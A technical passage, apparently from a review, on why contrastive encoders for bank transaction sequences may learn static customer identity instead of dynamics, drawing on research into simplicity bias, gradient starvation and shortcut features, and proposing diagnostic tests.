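- the hidden variables are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, though they may depend on one another;
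- the encoder $g$ is smooth, has exactly as many output dimensions as there are content variables, and reaches the global minimum of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\right] - H(g(x))$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the two views. The first term shrinks as their representations move together, and the second rewards the encoder for spreading representations out. As a result, $g(x)$ contains all the information about content and nothing else. Using style would sometimes give the two views different outputs, which would raise the first term, and dropping part of the content would leave the output with less entropy than it could have.

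InfoNCE also pulls positives together and pushes everything else apart, although it does not minimise this expression directly. As the number of negatives grows, this repulsion approaches the entropy term, so the theorem describes InfoNCE in the limit.

In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried to predict both blocks from the learned representation. When the variables were independent and all the style variables changed, the predictions explained essentially all of the variation in content and 7% of the variation in style. When style depended on content, the share explained for style rose to 80%, probably because content then helps to predict style. So a bank's representation of identity alone could still predict changing quantities fairly well if young customers at city branches tend to spend in similar ways.

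The theorem is about augmented views, so applying it to customers is an inference. If the two views are windows from the same customer, the static fields $C$ are content and the activity $F$ is style. The encoder should then keep identity and discard activity, even if the activity is partly predictable, because the theorem allows the new style to depend on the old. A result from Sokoban fits this reading. When Ziarko and colleagues compared the outputs of a single encoder directly, the representations grouped by maze.

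The theorem doesn't fit this case exactly, because it assumes continuous variables and branches and occupations are discrete, although von Kügelgen and colleagues expect the result to hold more broadly. The encoder's number of dimensions matters more. When they gave the encoder more dimensions than there was content, it used the spare ones for some of the style, since that increases entropy. A bank's encoder with hundreds of dimensions may likewise have room to represent activity as well as a few static fields.

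Variables in real data do not divide neatly into those that never change and those that do. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) let every hidden variable change between the two views, but some more than others. In a simulation with five variables of each kind, an encoder trained with standard InfoNCE retained almost nothing about the five that changed more. A modified loss, which learns a separate scale for each variable, recovered both groups, so the information was available and the standard loss led the encoder to drop it. By analogy, an encoder might drop information about a slowly growing debt because a birth year is steadier.

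### Where contrastive predictive coding departs from the theorem

The content-and-style theorem applies to objectives that compare two representations directly, so a feature can only help if it is the same in both. CPC first multiplies the context by the matrix $W_k$ to predict the future representation. A feature that changes predictably can therefore also raise the score, and the theorem doesn't imply that CPC must discard it.

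In *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024) study hidden states that evolve by a fixed rule plus random noise, and treat CPC as a special case of their method. They prove that contrastive learning cannot identify the rule without a component that predicts the next state. Under suitable assumptions, adding this component lets it recover both the states and the rule, up to a linear transformation and a shift. In one simulation, where the state rotated by a few degrees at each step, the representation explained 99% of the variation in the true states with a linear predictor and 74% without one, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

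This result doesn't extend to a static identifier. The proof assumes Gaussian noise in the hidden state, and the representation it recovers stretches each direction in inverse proportion to the noise in that direction. A constant identifier has no noise, so the stretch would be infinite. If noise changed an identifier by 0.001 per step and an account balance by 1, the encoder would stretch the identifier a thousand times more than the balance. If the identifier and balance varied about equally between customers, distances between representations would depend almost entirely on identity.

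A predictor allows CPC to learn dynamics but doesn't require it to, because $W_k$ can also pass identity through unchanged. The identity-only floor is the same with or without the predictor. Butvinik and colleagues used a predictive objective of this kind, and in preliminary experiments their fraud model still took the shortcut when they fed static features directly into the encoder.

Both theorems also assume that training reaches the global optimum, but a real network can end up far from it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object and made positive pairs by cropping each image twice to small regions. The kind of object was the same in both crops, so by the theorem the encoder should have kept it. The representation captured the background colour almost perfectly, but a linear classifier could identify the object only 14% of the time, which is chance level for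 seven kinds.

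## Why an easy feature crowds out the others

An encoder that matches birth years could lower its loss slightly further by also learning how debts build up. Whether it does depends on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Researchers have studied this mostly in supervised classifiers, where they can plant several useful features in the data and see which ones the network uses.

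### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how simple a feature is by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes along it. If one class has high values and the other low values, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four. They built datasets in which one single-cut feature and many banded features each predicted the label perfectly. After training a network, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples to see whether the network used that feature.

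Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the banded features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing, so they could learn the banded ones.

The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified all the examples correctly from the digit, without using the photograph. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it couldn't rely on the digit.

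Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is less accurate than the others. In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each banded feature allowed 100%. Networks trained on both kinds used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't help.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. But matching a static field is about as simple as a rule can be. If the encoder copies a branch code into the representation, the dot product is already higher for two sequences that share the code. To use the fact that overdrafts follow missed salaries, the encoder has to recognise salary payments, detect when one is missing and relate the gap to later overdrafts.

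### Gradient starvation

An easy feature crowds out the others partly because learning it early weakens the training signal for the rest. Let $p_+$ be the probability the model gives the true continuation. The gradient of InfoNCE with respect to the positive's score is $-(1-p_+)$, and the gradient with respect to each negative's score is that negative's probability. As $p_+$ approaches 1, these gradients all go to zero, so the anchor has almost no further effect on the weights.

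In the earlier example with four candidates, raising A's score from 2 to 5 reduced $1-p_+$ from 0.36 to 0.03. If the encoder achieved this by matching birth years, the anchor now provides only about a thirteenth as much training signal for learning anything else.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect. It considers a feature that is present in every example of a class and another that is present in only some, and shows that the common one slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and $z_2^*$ the network's response to another feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

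$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening the first makes the trained network respond less to the second. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the training examples, with the stronger one starving the weaker.

The proof is for two-class classification with cross-entropy, using very wide networks, which behave almost linearly. InfoNCE is a cross-entropy over $N$ candidates, so the same mechanism should operate, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

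Pezeshki and colleagues also give a small demonstration with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate.

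For the bank, only 2.5% of anchors have a negative that matches them on all four static fields. Once the encoder has learned to compare these fields, the number of anchors that push it strongly towards dynamics falls from all 256 in a batch to about six. The outcome therefore depends on how much the encoder learns about dynamics before it learns to match identities.

### Predictivity and availability

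*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect which feature a network learns first. A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Each number set how far the input moved along a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Multiplying one number by a constant made that feature more available without changing how well it predicted the label.

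In one setting studied by Hermann and colleagues, the core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. Even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent, because the two features were correlated. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The networks relied on it too much, and one plotted in the paper scored 0.53. This bias grew with depth and was small in purely linear networks.

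Their theory for a network with one hidden layer gives a rough rule that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures its predictivity. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.04, so the shortcut overtakes the core feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold matters less than the broader point that a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a small difference in accuracy.

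In practice, the two properties are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label. The paper also finds that its measure can miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one, so a bank that found and dealt with the branch code might still have a problem with birth year.

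Static fields score highly on both properties. Combined, they rule out nearly every negative from another customer. If the bank attaches them to every transaction, a window of 50 transactions repeats them 50 times, and Hermann and colleagues count repetition as a form of amplification.

### Random bits as a stand-in for identity

Chen and colleagues tested the same competition in contrastive learning using SimCLR, a standard method for images. SimCLR treats two altered copies of a picture as a positive pair and the other pictures in the batch as negatives.

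One dataset put two handwritten digits on a canvas. The first was always 20 pixels wide, and the second ranged from 20 to 80. After pretraining, linear probes had to identify a small digit shown alone.

| Width of second digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
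| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

Supervised training on the labels preserved information about the small digit at every size of the neighbouring digit. With SimCLR, a large enough neighbour reduced accuracy on the small digit almost to that of an untrained network, while the large digit remained easy to identify. A lower temperature delayed this but did not prevent it.

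Another dataset consists of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with handwritten digits placed over them. As the number of different digits in the training set grew, probes classified the digits more accurately and the objects much less accurately. A supervised network's accuracy on the objects hardly changed.

RandBit is the dataset closest to the bank's problem. Chen and colleagues added extra channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, and filled each one with a single binary digit of a random number, repeated at every pixel. The usual cropping and colour changes applied only to the real image, so both copies of an image kept the same bits.

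A few extra bits ruined the representation of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the photograph completely. The damage was just as severe on ImageNet. Other contrastive losses, different batch sizes and a stored memory of additional negatives did not prevent it. Lower temperatures helped slightly but gave worse representations when there were no extra bits.

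Larger batches are an impractical remedy, given the exponential growth described earlier. In the experiment behind that result, Chen and colleagues trained networks without positive pairs, using only the part of the loss that spreads representations apart. They showed how soon this part stops improving as bits are added, but did not show that a large enough batch would restore the image features.

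The random bits behave much like a customer identifier. They are the same in the anchor and the positive, usually differ between images, and are easy to read, but they are useless for recognising what is in the picture. The amount of information is also similar. Four fields, each with ten equally common values, hold 13.3 bits in total, and fewer than 15 random bits were enough to stop CIFAR-10 encoders from learning what was in the photograph.

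The bank's problem is harder than RandBit's in one respect. In RandBit, the object in a photograph is the same in both copies, so one constant feature displaces another. A customer's activity changes between windows and only partly predicts what comes next, so static fields can displace it more easily. But age and occupation help to predict spending, whereas random bits contain no information about the picture. An encoder that learned only static fields would therefore be more useful to a bank than a RandBit encoder is for recognising objects.

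### Two encoders with the same loss

Training these encoders for longer might not have helped. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that an encoder can miss a feature completely and still reach the lowest possible loss.

They treat an input as a combination of independent features and define two extremes:

- An encoder *suppresses* a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. An encoder that suppressed overdrafts would give the same spread of vectors for windows with and without them.
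- An encoder *distinguishes* a feature if inputs with different values of it never share a representation.

Many encoders do neither, for example if windows with overdrafts tend to have different vectors from the rest but sometimes overlap with them.

Proposition 1 considers InfoNCE with unlimited negatives and assumes that every feature is uniformly distributed over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output. Under these conditions, for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it both reach the minimum loss.

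The proof constructs an encoder that outputs only one feature, say colour. Augmentation leaves the hidden features unchanged, so both copies of an image get the same representation. Colour is spread evenly over the sphere, so the representations are too. Together, these two properties minimise the loss. This encoder distinguishes colour and suppresses shape, while an encoder that outputs only shape does the opposite and has the same loss.

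Under the content-and-style theorem, the encoder keeps everything the two views share, which seems to contradict this. The results differ because the output in the theorem has exactly enough dimensions for all the shared content, while in Proposition 1 one feature is enough to fill it. Proposition 1 also compares features that are equally constant across the two copies. In the bank example, an encoder could therefore learn branches and omit birth years without increasing its loss. For dynamics, the relevant limit is still the identity-only floor.

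Under the same assumptions about the features, if the anchor, positive and negatives all have the same value of some feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature (Proposition 2). For instance, to separate customers who all use one branch, the best encoder spreads their vectors over the whole sphere. It does the same for the customers of every other branch, so the distribution of vectors doesn't depend on the branch.

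The choice of negatives therefore determines which features are worth learning, but it can also keep the encoder from learning useful ones. If every negative matched the anchor's spending habits, the encoder would not learn those habits, which a fraud model needs for comparison.

Robinson and colleagues also tested whether a lower loss means a better representation. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. The encoders differed in temperature and in their emphasis on hard negatives, the negatives most similar to the anchor. Encoders with lower loss had lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. Colour was the easy feature, since a probe could read it accurately even from an untrained network.

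Making the contrastive task harder, with lower temperatures or harder negatives, reversed the result: the encoder represented shape and texture better but colour worse. In a companion dataset with digits printed over photographs, a task that was too easy left the encoder worse at recognising the objects than it had been before training. Robinson and colleagues address this trade-off with implicit feature modification, an adversarial method that alters the representations during training.

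Robinson and colleagues calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5 to make the encoders comparable. This favors encoders trained at that temperature with ordinary negatives, so it may explain part of the correlation with loss. Even so, a bank that kept whichever encoder had the lowest validation loss could end up with the one that relies most on identity.

### Objectives that don't compare customers

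Dropping the negatives is not enough to avoid the problem. BYOL, for example, trains a network to predict the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself gives to another view of the same image. In preliminary tests on RandBit, Chen and colleagues found that BYOL also lost the image features. They expect the same result from methods that sort images into clusters, because random bits make perfect clusters.

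The random bits barely affected a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it. The bits help the model reconstruct the extra channels but not the picture, so it still has to learn about the picture to reduce its loss.

The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts a customer's next activity, $F^+$. Using only the static fields $C$, its lowest possible loss is the entropy $H(F^+ \mid C)$. If it also uses the customer's past activity $F$, the loss can fall to $H(F^+ \mid F, C)$. The difference is

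$$H(F^+ \mid C) - H(F^+ \mid F, C) = I(F; F^+ \mid C)$$

which is all the information that dynamics contain. In the example with spending bands, that is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. A contrastive model that has learned to match the four static fields can gain at most 0.02 nats. The calculation gives the available reward, though, and a network may still fail to find the features that would earn it.

*MLEM* (Moskvoretskii, Osin and colleagues, 2024) compared a contrastive model, CoLES, with a generative model on event sequences. The generative model compressed a sequence into one vector and used it to reconstruct the sequence event by event. Both models used the same type of encoder. The table gives results for linear probes on the frozen representations.

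| What the probe predicts | Measure | Contrastive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default by a bank customer | AUC | 0.678 | 0.753 |
| A bank customer's age group | accuracy | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| Payment by an online shopper within 7 days | AUC | 0.680 | 0.689 |
| Death of a hospital patient | AUC | 0.819 | 0.759 |
| Length of a simulated pendulum | squared error (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.74 |

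The generative representations were much better for predicting default, while the contrastive ones were slightly better for age group, which is nearly static. The generative model was also better at predicting the category of the next event, with 43% against 37% on the default dataset and 35% against 22% for the online shoppers. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the generative model was trained to predict events.

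The hospital result is the opposite. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the generative task was too difficult because the dataset was small and many measurements were missing.

The pendulum is a more informative exception. Its length stays constant throughout a sequence, so it is a static identifier. But the researchers divided the coordinates by the length, so the length can be inferred only from the timing of the swing. A contrastive model therefore has to learn about the motion to recognise the pendulum. Shuffling the order of the observations raised the error of the contrastive representation by 368%, compared with 92% for the generative one. Contrastive training across entities can evidently capture dynamics if no easier identifier is available.

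On the two bank datasets, shuffling the events changed the results by less than 2% for either model. So the generative model's advantage on default may come from better capturing which kinds of transactions a customer makes, rather than from learning their order.

### Next-event prediction in 2026

According to *CADENCE* (2026), Visa's TREASURE learned to predict each cardholder's next transaction from six billion card transactions, and Nubank and Featurespace have trained similar models. For a direct comparison with contrastive training, Burakov trained CoLES on the same public bank data as EventGPT and tested both with the same kind of probe.

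EventGPT had an average AUC of 0.786 across four types of product purchase, and two runs of CoLES had 0.771 and 0.772. EventGPT's additional location data doesn't explain the difference, since a version trained only on transactions scored 0.793. Both methods did worse than hand-crafted features, which scored 0.816.

EventGPT beat CoLES on three of the four products, on churn, and on all five tests of whether a customer would make a certain kind of transaction for the first time. CoLES did better on the fourth product, scoring 0.784 and 0.795 against EventGPT's 0.754. For that product, removing the static profile fields from the hand-crafted features reduced their AUC by 0.036, compared with an average reduction of 0.010 across all four. This fits the idea that CoLES is better at capturing stable traits, although one product is weak evidence.

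First-time transactions are a useful test because a model can't predict them by repeating what a customer has done before. Burakov tested EventGPT on 74 kinds of first-time transaction, without training on labels, against a simple baseline that used the last ten events and the customer's recent level of activity. EventGPT was clearly better on 48 kinds and clearly worse on 7. When forecasting a whole month, it did worse than simply repeating the customer's previous month. Its simulated months shared 45.9% of their transactions with the real ones, compared with 54.5% for repetition.

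Next-event prediction also has easy features. Burakov trained a simpler model of about the same size as EventGPT. It reached a lower prediction loss (0.94 against 1.02), but its representations were no better for predicting purchases. The difference in loss was largest for the customer's location, which often repeats from one event to the next. The two models predicted the kind of event that would follow about equally well.

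Static information can also be too weak in such a model. The final version of EventGPT received four profile fields at the start of each history, but giving the same fields directly to the probe still raised the average AUC from 0.786 to 0.800. Its representations therefore contained too little static information about the customer, at least for predicting product purchases.

Ostroukhov and colleagues train their model to fill in hidden events, which also avoids comparing customers. *CADENCE* notes that this model only modestly improved predictions of whether a subscription payment would repeat the following month, and that making the model a hundred times larger hardly helped. *TAPES* (2026) points out that a target can be predictable without producing useful representations. Its method runs short pretraining trials with different sets of targets, then keeps the set whose representations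 work best on the task the bank cares about.

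## Tests for whether a model has learned identity or dynamics

An encoder that tracks changes in a customer's finances can reach almost the same contrastive loss as one that only identifies the customer, so a bank needs other tests to tell them apart. Many of these tests show only that identity is present or useful, so the bank still has to check whether dynamics are missing.

### Training on static fields alone

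The bank can repeat the pretraining with the same batches and negatives but give the model only the fields that stay constant for each customer, such as branch and birth year. This is the contrastive version of the hypothesis-only test for natural language inference. If the full model reaches a loss of 0.05 and the static-only model reaches 0.07, compared with a chance level of 5.55, the static fields are enough to solve almost the whole task.

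This shows that a shortcut is available, but the full model may not rely on it. To find out, the bank can swap static fields between customers and check whether the trained model's accuracy falls, much as Shah and colleagues shuffled features in the inputs to their classifiers. A fall shows that the model relies on the fields, but not that it has failed to learn dynamics, since even a perfect model rejects candidates whose static fields don't match.

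A more informative test is to give every candidate the anchor's static fields. The fields then no longer distinguish the candidates, so any remaining accuracy has to come from the events. However, a model may do badly on some of the resulting inputs, such as a pensioner's birth year attached to a student's payments, just because it has never seen anything similar.

Spending habits can identify a customer too, so a high loss for the static-only model doesn't rule out an identity shortcut.

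### Comparing the loss with the identity-only floor

The bank can calculate the identity-only floor without training a model. For each anchor in its real batches, it counts the $m$ negatives that share all the anchor's static values, then averages $\log(1+m)$ over the anchors. If the trained model's loss is at the floor, matching identities is enough to explain it. If the loss is below the floor, the model must be using something beyond the static fields used in the count. A loss above the floor is harder to interpret, since the model may be matching identities imperfectly or combining weak identity cues with some dynamics.

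With the four fields from the earlier example, the floor is only 0.02, which leaves almost no room for a visible difference. The bank can raise the floor to the chance level of 5.55 by testing the finished model on batches in which all the customers share the same four values. The model can then get below the floor only by using other information, which may be another identifier that nobody counted, as researchers found in a language model.

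### Position and document shortcuts in a language model

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, split a 125-million-parameter transformer into two halves and trained each with its own loss. No training signal passed from the second half back to the first, which would make it easier to spread training over loosely connected computers. The second half learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The first half needed a task that would make its output useful to the second, and one they tried was CPC, with the first half's own internal vectors for later tokens as the targets.

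At first, the negatives came from the same sequence of 4,096 tokens. The contrastive loss fell as low as 0.09, compared with 8.3 at chance. But a transformer's internal vectors carry each token's position, and the candidates all had different positions, so the model could pick the correct one by position without representing the text. The first half of the model ended up encoding position and no content. When Moon and colleagues stopped the run, the whole model's next-token loss was 7.33, compared with 2.77 for a model trained in the ordinary way. These losses correspond to perplexities (the exponential of the loss) of about 1,500 and 16.

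Moon and colleagues then drew the negatives from the same position in other sequences. Every candidate now had the same position, so a model using position alone could not reduce the contrastive loss below the logarithm of the batch size, about 2.8. They also added next-token prediction to the first half's training. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5. They attribute the drop to document identity, since rough traces of which document a token came from were enough to pick out the right sequence.

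| Training task for the first half | Contrastive loss | Final next-token loss | Excess over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, negatives from the same sequence | 0.09 at its lowest (chance 8.3) | 7.33 | 4.56 |
| Next token plus CPC, negatives from the same position in other sequences | 0.5 (position alone 2.8) | 2.925 | 0.154 |
| Next token | none | 2.799 | 0.028 |
| Next two tokens | none | 2.788 | 0.017 |

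The increase in the final loss is stronger evidence that the model used document identity than the contrastive loss of 0.5, because real prediction of the text would also have pushed the contrastive loss below 2.8. Adding CPC to next-token prediction raised the excess loss from 0.028 to 0.154, whereas useful information about the future should have lowered it. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but they estimated the variation between runs at about 0.0025, far less than this difference.

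A bank could make both mistakes. Its model might use the date if the bank compared windows from the same customer, or the customer's identity if the bank matched the dates but drew the windows from different customers.

### Retrieving the continuation among windows of the same entity

For this test, the bank gives the trained model an anchor, its true continuation and, say, 15 other windows from the same customer. All 16 candidates have the same branch and birth year, so the model can't use these fields to tell them apart. If it finds the continuation 99% of the time among other customers' windows but only 6% of the time here, which is chance level, it has learned little beyond identity.

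A high score can mislead, as the same-sequence result of Moon and colleagues shows. Before running the test, the bank should remove dates, transaction counters and anything else that reveals a window's place in the history. Neighbouring weeks may also resemble each other for trivial reasons, such as a holiday that spans both, so the wrong candidates should include weeks close to the true one.

A low score is ambiguous if the customer's weeks are all alike, because even a perfect model will then often choose the wrong week. Surkov, Osin and colleagues (2025), in *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data*, measured how similar the mix of events is in different windows of the same history, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.84 in one large banking dataset and 0.36 in data from a music-streaming service.

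Speech researchers use a related test called ABX. It takes three short sounds, $a$, $b$ and $x$, where $a$ and $x$ contain the same phone and $b$ contains a different one. The encoder makes an error if its representation of $x$ is closer to $b$ than to $a$. In the within-speaker version, all three sounds come from one person. In the across-speaker version, $a$ and $b$ come from one person and $x$ comes from another.

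An encoder that represented only the speaker would be wrong about half the time within speakers, because it would have no basis for telling phones apart. Bhati, Villalba and colleagues (2023), in *Regularizing Contrastive Predictive Coding for Speech Applications*, measured CPC error rates of 7.2% within speakers and 9.9% across speakers. So CPC had learned a good deal about phones, though the higher error rate across speakers suggests that differences between voices interfered somewhat with the comparison.

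The result also depends on which layer the representations come from. In *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (2020), a small CPC model had error rates of 6.24% within speakers and 8.17% across speakers at its best layer, but 10.26% and 14.17% at another. Testing only the final layer could therefore miss dynamics that an earlier layer represents well.

The bank could run this test by comparing windows with and without a missed salary. If an encoder can match two windows that both contain a missed salary when they come from the same customer, but not when they come from different customers, its representation of the event depends on the customer.

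### Shuffling or freezing time

If a model uses the order of events, shuffling them should hurt its predictions. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for classifying event sequences, shuffled the test sequences for a model trained on ordered ones. It also trained new models without timestamps, on either ordered or shuffled sequences. The table shows the change in performance relative to a model given ordered data with timestamps.

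| Model and test | Bank customers | Simulated pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| CoLES, shuffled at test | −0.09% | −84.49% |
| Transformer, shuffled at test | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Recurrent network, retrained in order without timestamps | −0.89% | −59.43% |
| Recurrent network, retrained shuffled without timestamps | −0.96% | −63.87% |

The retrained recurrent networks did almost equally well with and without the correct order of bank transactions, so the labels in the bank data barely depend on order. The small drop in the first row therefore doesn't show that contrastive training made CoLES ignore order. A small drop can also mean that the task doesn't need order, and the bank has to retrain on shuffled data to check this.

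The transformer's zero change after shuffling on the pendulum data has a different cause. The transformer identified the pendulum correctly 65.8% of the time, compared with 18.6% for a model that saw only summary statistics, so it was almost certainly using the timing of the swing. *EBES* attached timestamps to the events before shuffling them, and a transformer without positional information can still use those timestamps in any order. A test of whether a model uses timing has to break the link between events and their timestamps.

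Financial models trained without a contrastive task can also be insensitive to order. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) trained transformers on Ethereum blockchain logs. For detecting trades on decentralised exchanges, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.943 with the events in order and 0.953 with them shuffled. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026) scrambled timing and order in an already trained model. The model's score fell from 0.573 to 0.566 with timing scrambled, 0.551 with order scrambled, and 0.549 with both scrambled.

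The order of events in bank data may carry little information. Surkov and colleagues found that shuffling whole histories multiplied perplexity by only 1.02 to 1.24 on three sets of bank transactions, but by 5 on Shakespeare's text and by 13 on an online shop's data. The mix of characters in the Shakespeare text was about as steady as the mix of events in the bank data, so a steady mix doesn't imply that order is unimportant.

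The choice of target also matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested shuffling only on attributes that describe a whole sequence, such as age group, and left those that change during the sequence, such as the next purchase, for later work. The length of the shuffled stretch matters too, because a debt that builds up over a year is still visible after payments are shuffled within each week.

Freezing the video is a more drastic test because it removes all change. Jenni, Meishvili and Favaro (2020), in *Video Representation Learning by Recognizing Temporal Transformations*, pretrained a network to recognise how they had altered a video's timing, for example by speeding it up or playing part of it backwards. They then repeated a single frame 16 times and trained a classifier on the network's features to name the action. Accuracy was 1.0%, roughly chance for 101 actions, compared with 58.1%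 on moving video. Features from a network trained on action labels gave 18.5% on frozen video and 56.5% on moving video.

The two networks were about equally accurate on moving video, but only the one trained on labels could recognise many actions from a still image. Jenni and colleagues acknowledge that the test is somewhat contrived because frozen video is an unusual input. The other network's 1.0% accuracy on still images may partly reflect features that break down when nothing moves, so it doesn't prove that the network ignores appearance in normal use.

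The bank could repeat one week of transactions to fill a customer's whole history. If the predictions were as accurate as before, they would depend little on change over time.

### Probing for identity and for something that changes

The bank should probe the representation for at least the customer's identity and a variable that changes within a customer's history, such as whether this month's salary arrived. The results indicate a shortcut if the probe recovers identity well but predicts the changing variable no better than the static fields do, while a network trained directly on that variable can predict it.

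High accuracy on identity does not show that a model has failed to learn dynamics, since CPC's speech representations hold information about both speakers and phones. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) reports that, in two models, the directions along which representations differ between speakers are almost at right angles to those along which they differ between phones. A linear probe can therefore read one kind of information with little interference from the other.

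Removing speaker information also helps less than one might expect. *Information Retrieval for ZeroSpeech 2021* (2021) projected out the directions that a speaker classifier used, and the across-speaker ABX error of a large CPC model fell only from 4.17% to 3.92% at best. Bhati and colleagues instead changed the training to encourage similar vectors for neighbouring moments. A speaker probe's accuracy dropped from 77.0% to 38.8%, while phone accuracy rose from 69.1% to 71.2%. If speaker information had been displacing phone information, losing so much of it should have raised phone accuracy more.

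*DEFT* (2026) reports that, for models of brain recordings (EEG), pretraining made it easier to tell which person a recording came from but improved predictions of the task labels only modestly. This may indicate a shortcut but doesn't prove one, because the labels might be hard to predict from EEG by any method.

A representation can still contain identity information when an identity probe fails. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) removed the linear information about identity from representations in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Linear probes fell to chance in all 12, but a nonlinear probe still recovered part of the identity. Testing whether the removal helped the main task was possible only where the labels varied within a person. If the label is a fixed trait, removing identity may also remove the information needed to predict it.

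For the same reason, age group is a poor test of dynamics. Even missed salaries are partly predictable from identity, because some customers have irregular jobs and often miss a salary. The bank can control for this by checking whether the probe distinguishes the months when a customer missed a salary from the months when the same customer was paid.

Some dynamic variables, such as temporal order, need no manual labels. Jenni and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of two clips from a video came first, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 76.9% with features from their own method, 66.6% with features from a network trained on action labels, and 57.8% with features from one trained to recognise rotated videos. The bank could test whether its model's features predict which of two months came first, provided that rising prices or the age of the account didn't reveal the order.

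### Testing pairs that differ in one change

A more controlled test compares two sequences that differ only by a known change. In *LingSante-Pulse*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 512 pairs of 30-second artificial waveforms. Both waveforms in a pair contained the same brief event, but it came 15 seconds later in one. The researchers froze several encoders and trained a linear probe on each to predict when the event happened.

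They measured the similarity of each pair's representations as well as the probe's *change error*:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta\hat{y}_i - \Delta y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta y_i \rVert^2}$$

Here $\Delta y_i$ is the true difference in timing between the members of pair $i$, and $\Delta\hat{y}_i$ is the difference the probe predicts. A perfect probe has an error of 0, and one that predicts the same time for both members has an error of 1.

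| Pretraining | Similarity within pairs | Similarity of unrelated waveforms | Change error |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE on two noisy copies of the full window | 0.639 | 0.069 | 0.481 |
| InfoNCE on the full window and a 15-second crop | 0.997 | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Random-feature prediction | 0.960 | 0.866 | 0.154 |

Training the encoder to match crops to full windows made its representations insensitive to when the event happened. A crop contains the event but not its position in the original window, so timing can't help match the two. The paired representations were almost identical, and the probe could not distinguish them.

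Random-feature prediction trains an encoder so that a linear model can predict randomly generated measurements of the waveform from the encoder's output. Its paired representations were also very similar, at 0.960, yet the probe recovered most of the change. The similarity score summarizes all directions, while a probe can pick out the few in which timing matters. This encoder also gave unrelated waveforms a similarity of 0.866, which makes 0.960 less remarkable. Yang and colleagues point out that similar embeddings don't prove that an encoder has lost temporal information.

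The gap in error between InfoNCE on full windows and random-feature prediction depends on which vector represents each waveform. The table uses a single summary vector. Averaging the vectors of all the short segments instead lowered the error to 0.258 for InfoNCE and raised it to 0.253 for random-feature prediction, so the gap almost disappeared. A bank that averages an encoder's vectors in production should also average them in the test.

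The bank could build its own pairs by copying a real customer's history and moving a missed salary from February to June. It would then check whether a probe for the date of the last missed salary predicts a later date for the edited copy.

### Evaluating on entities absent from training

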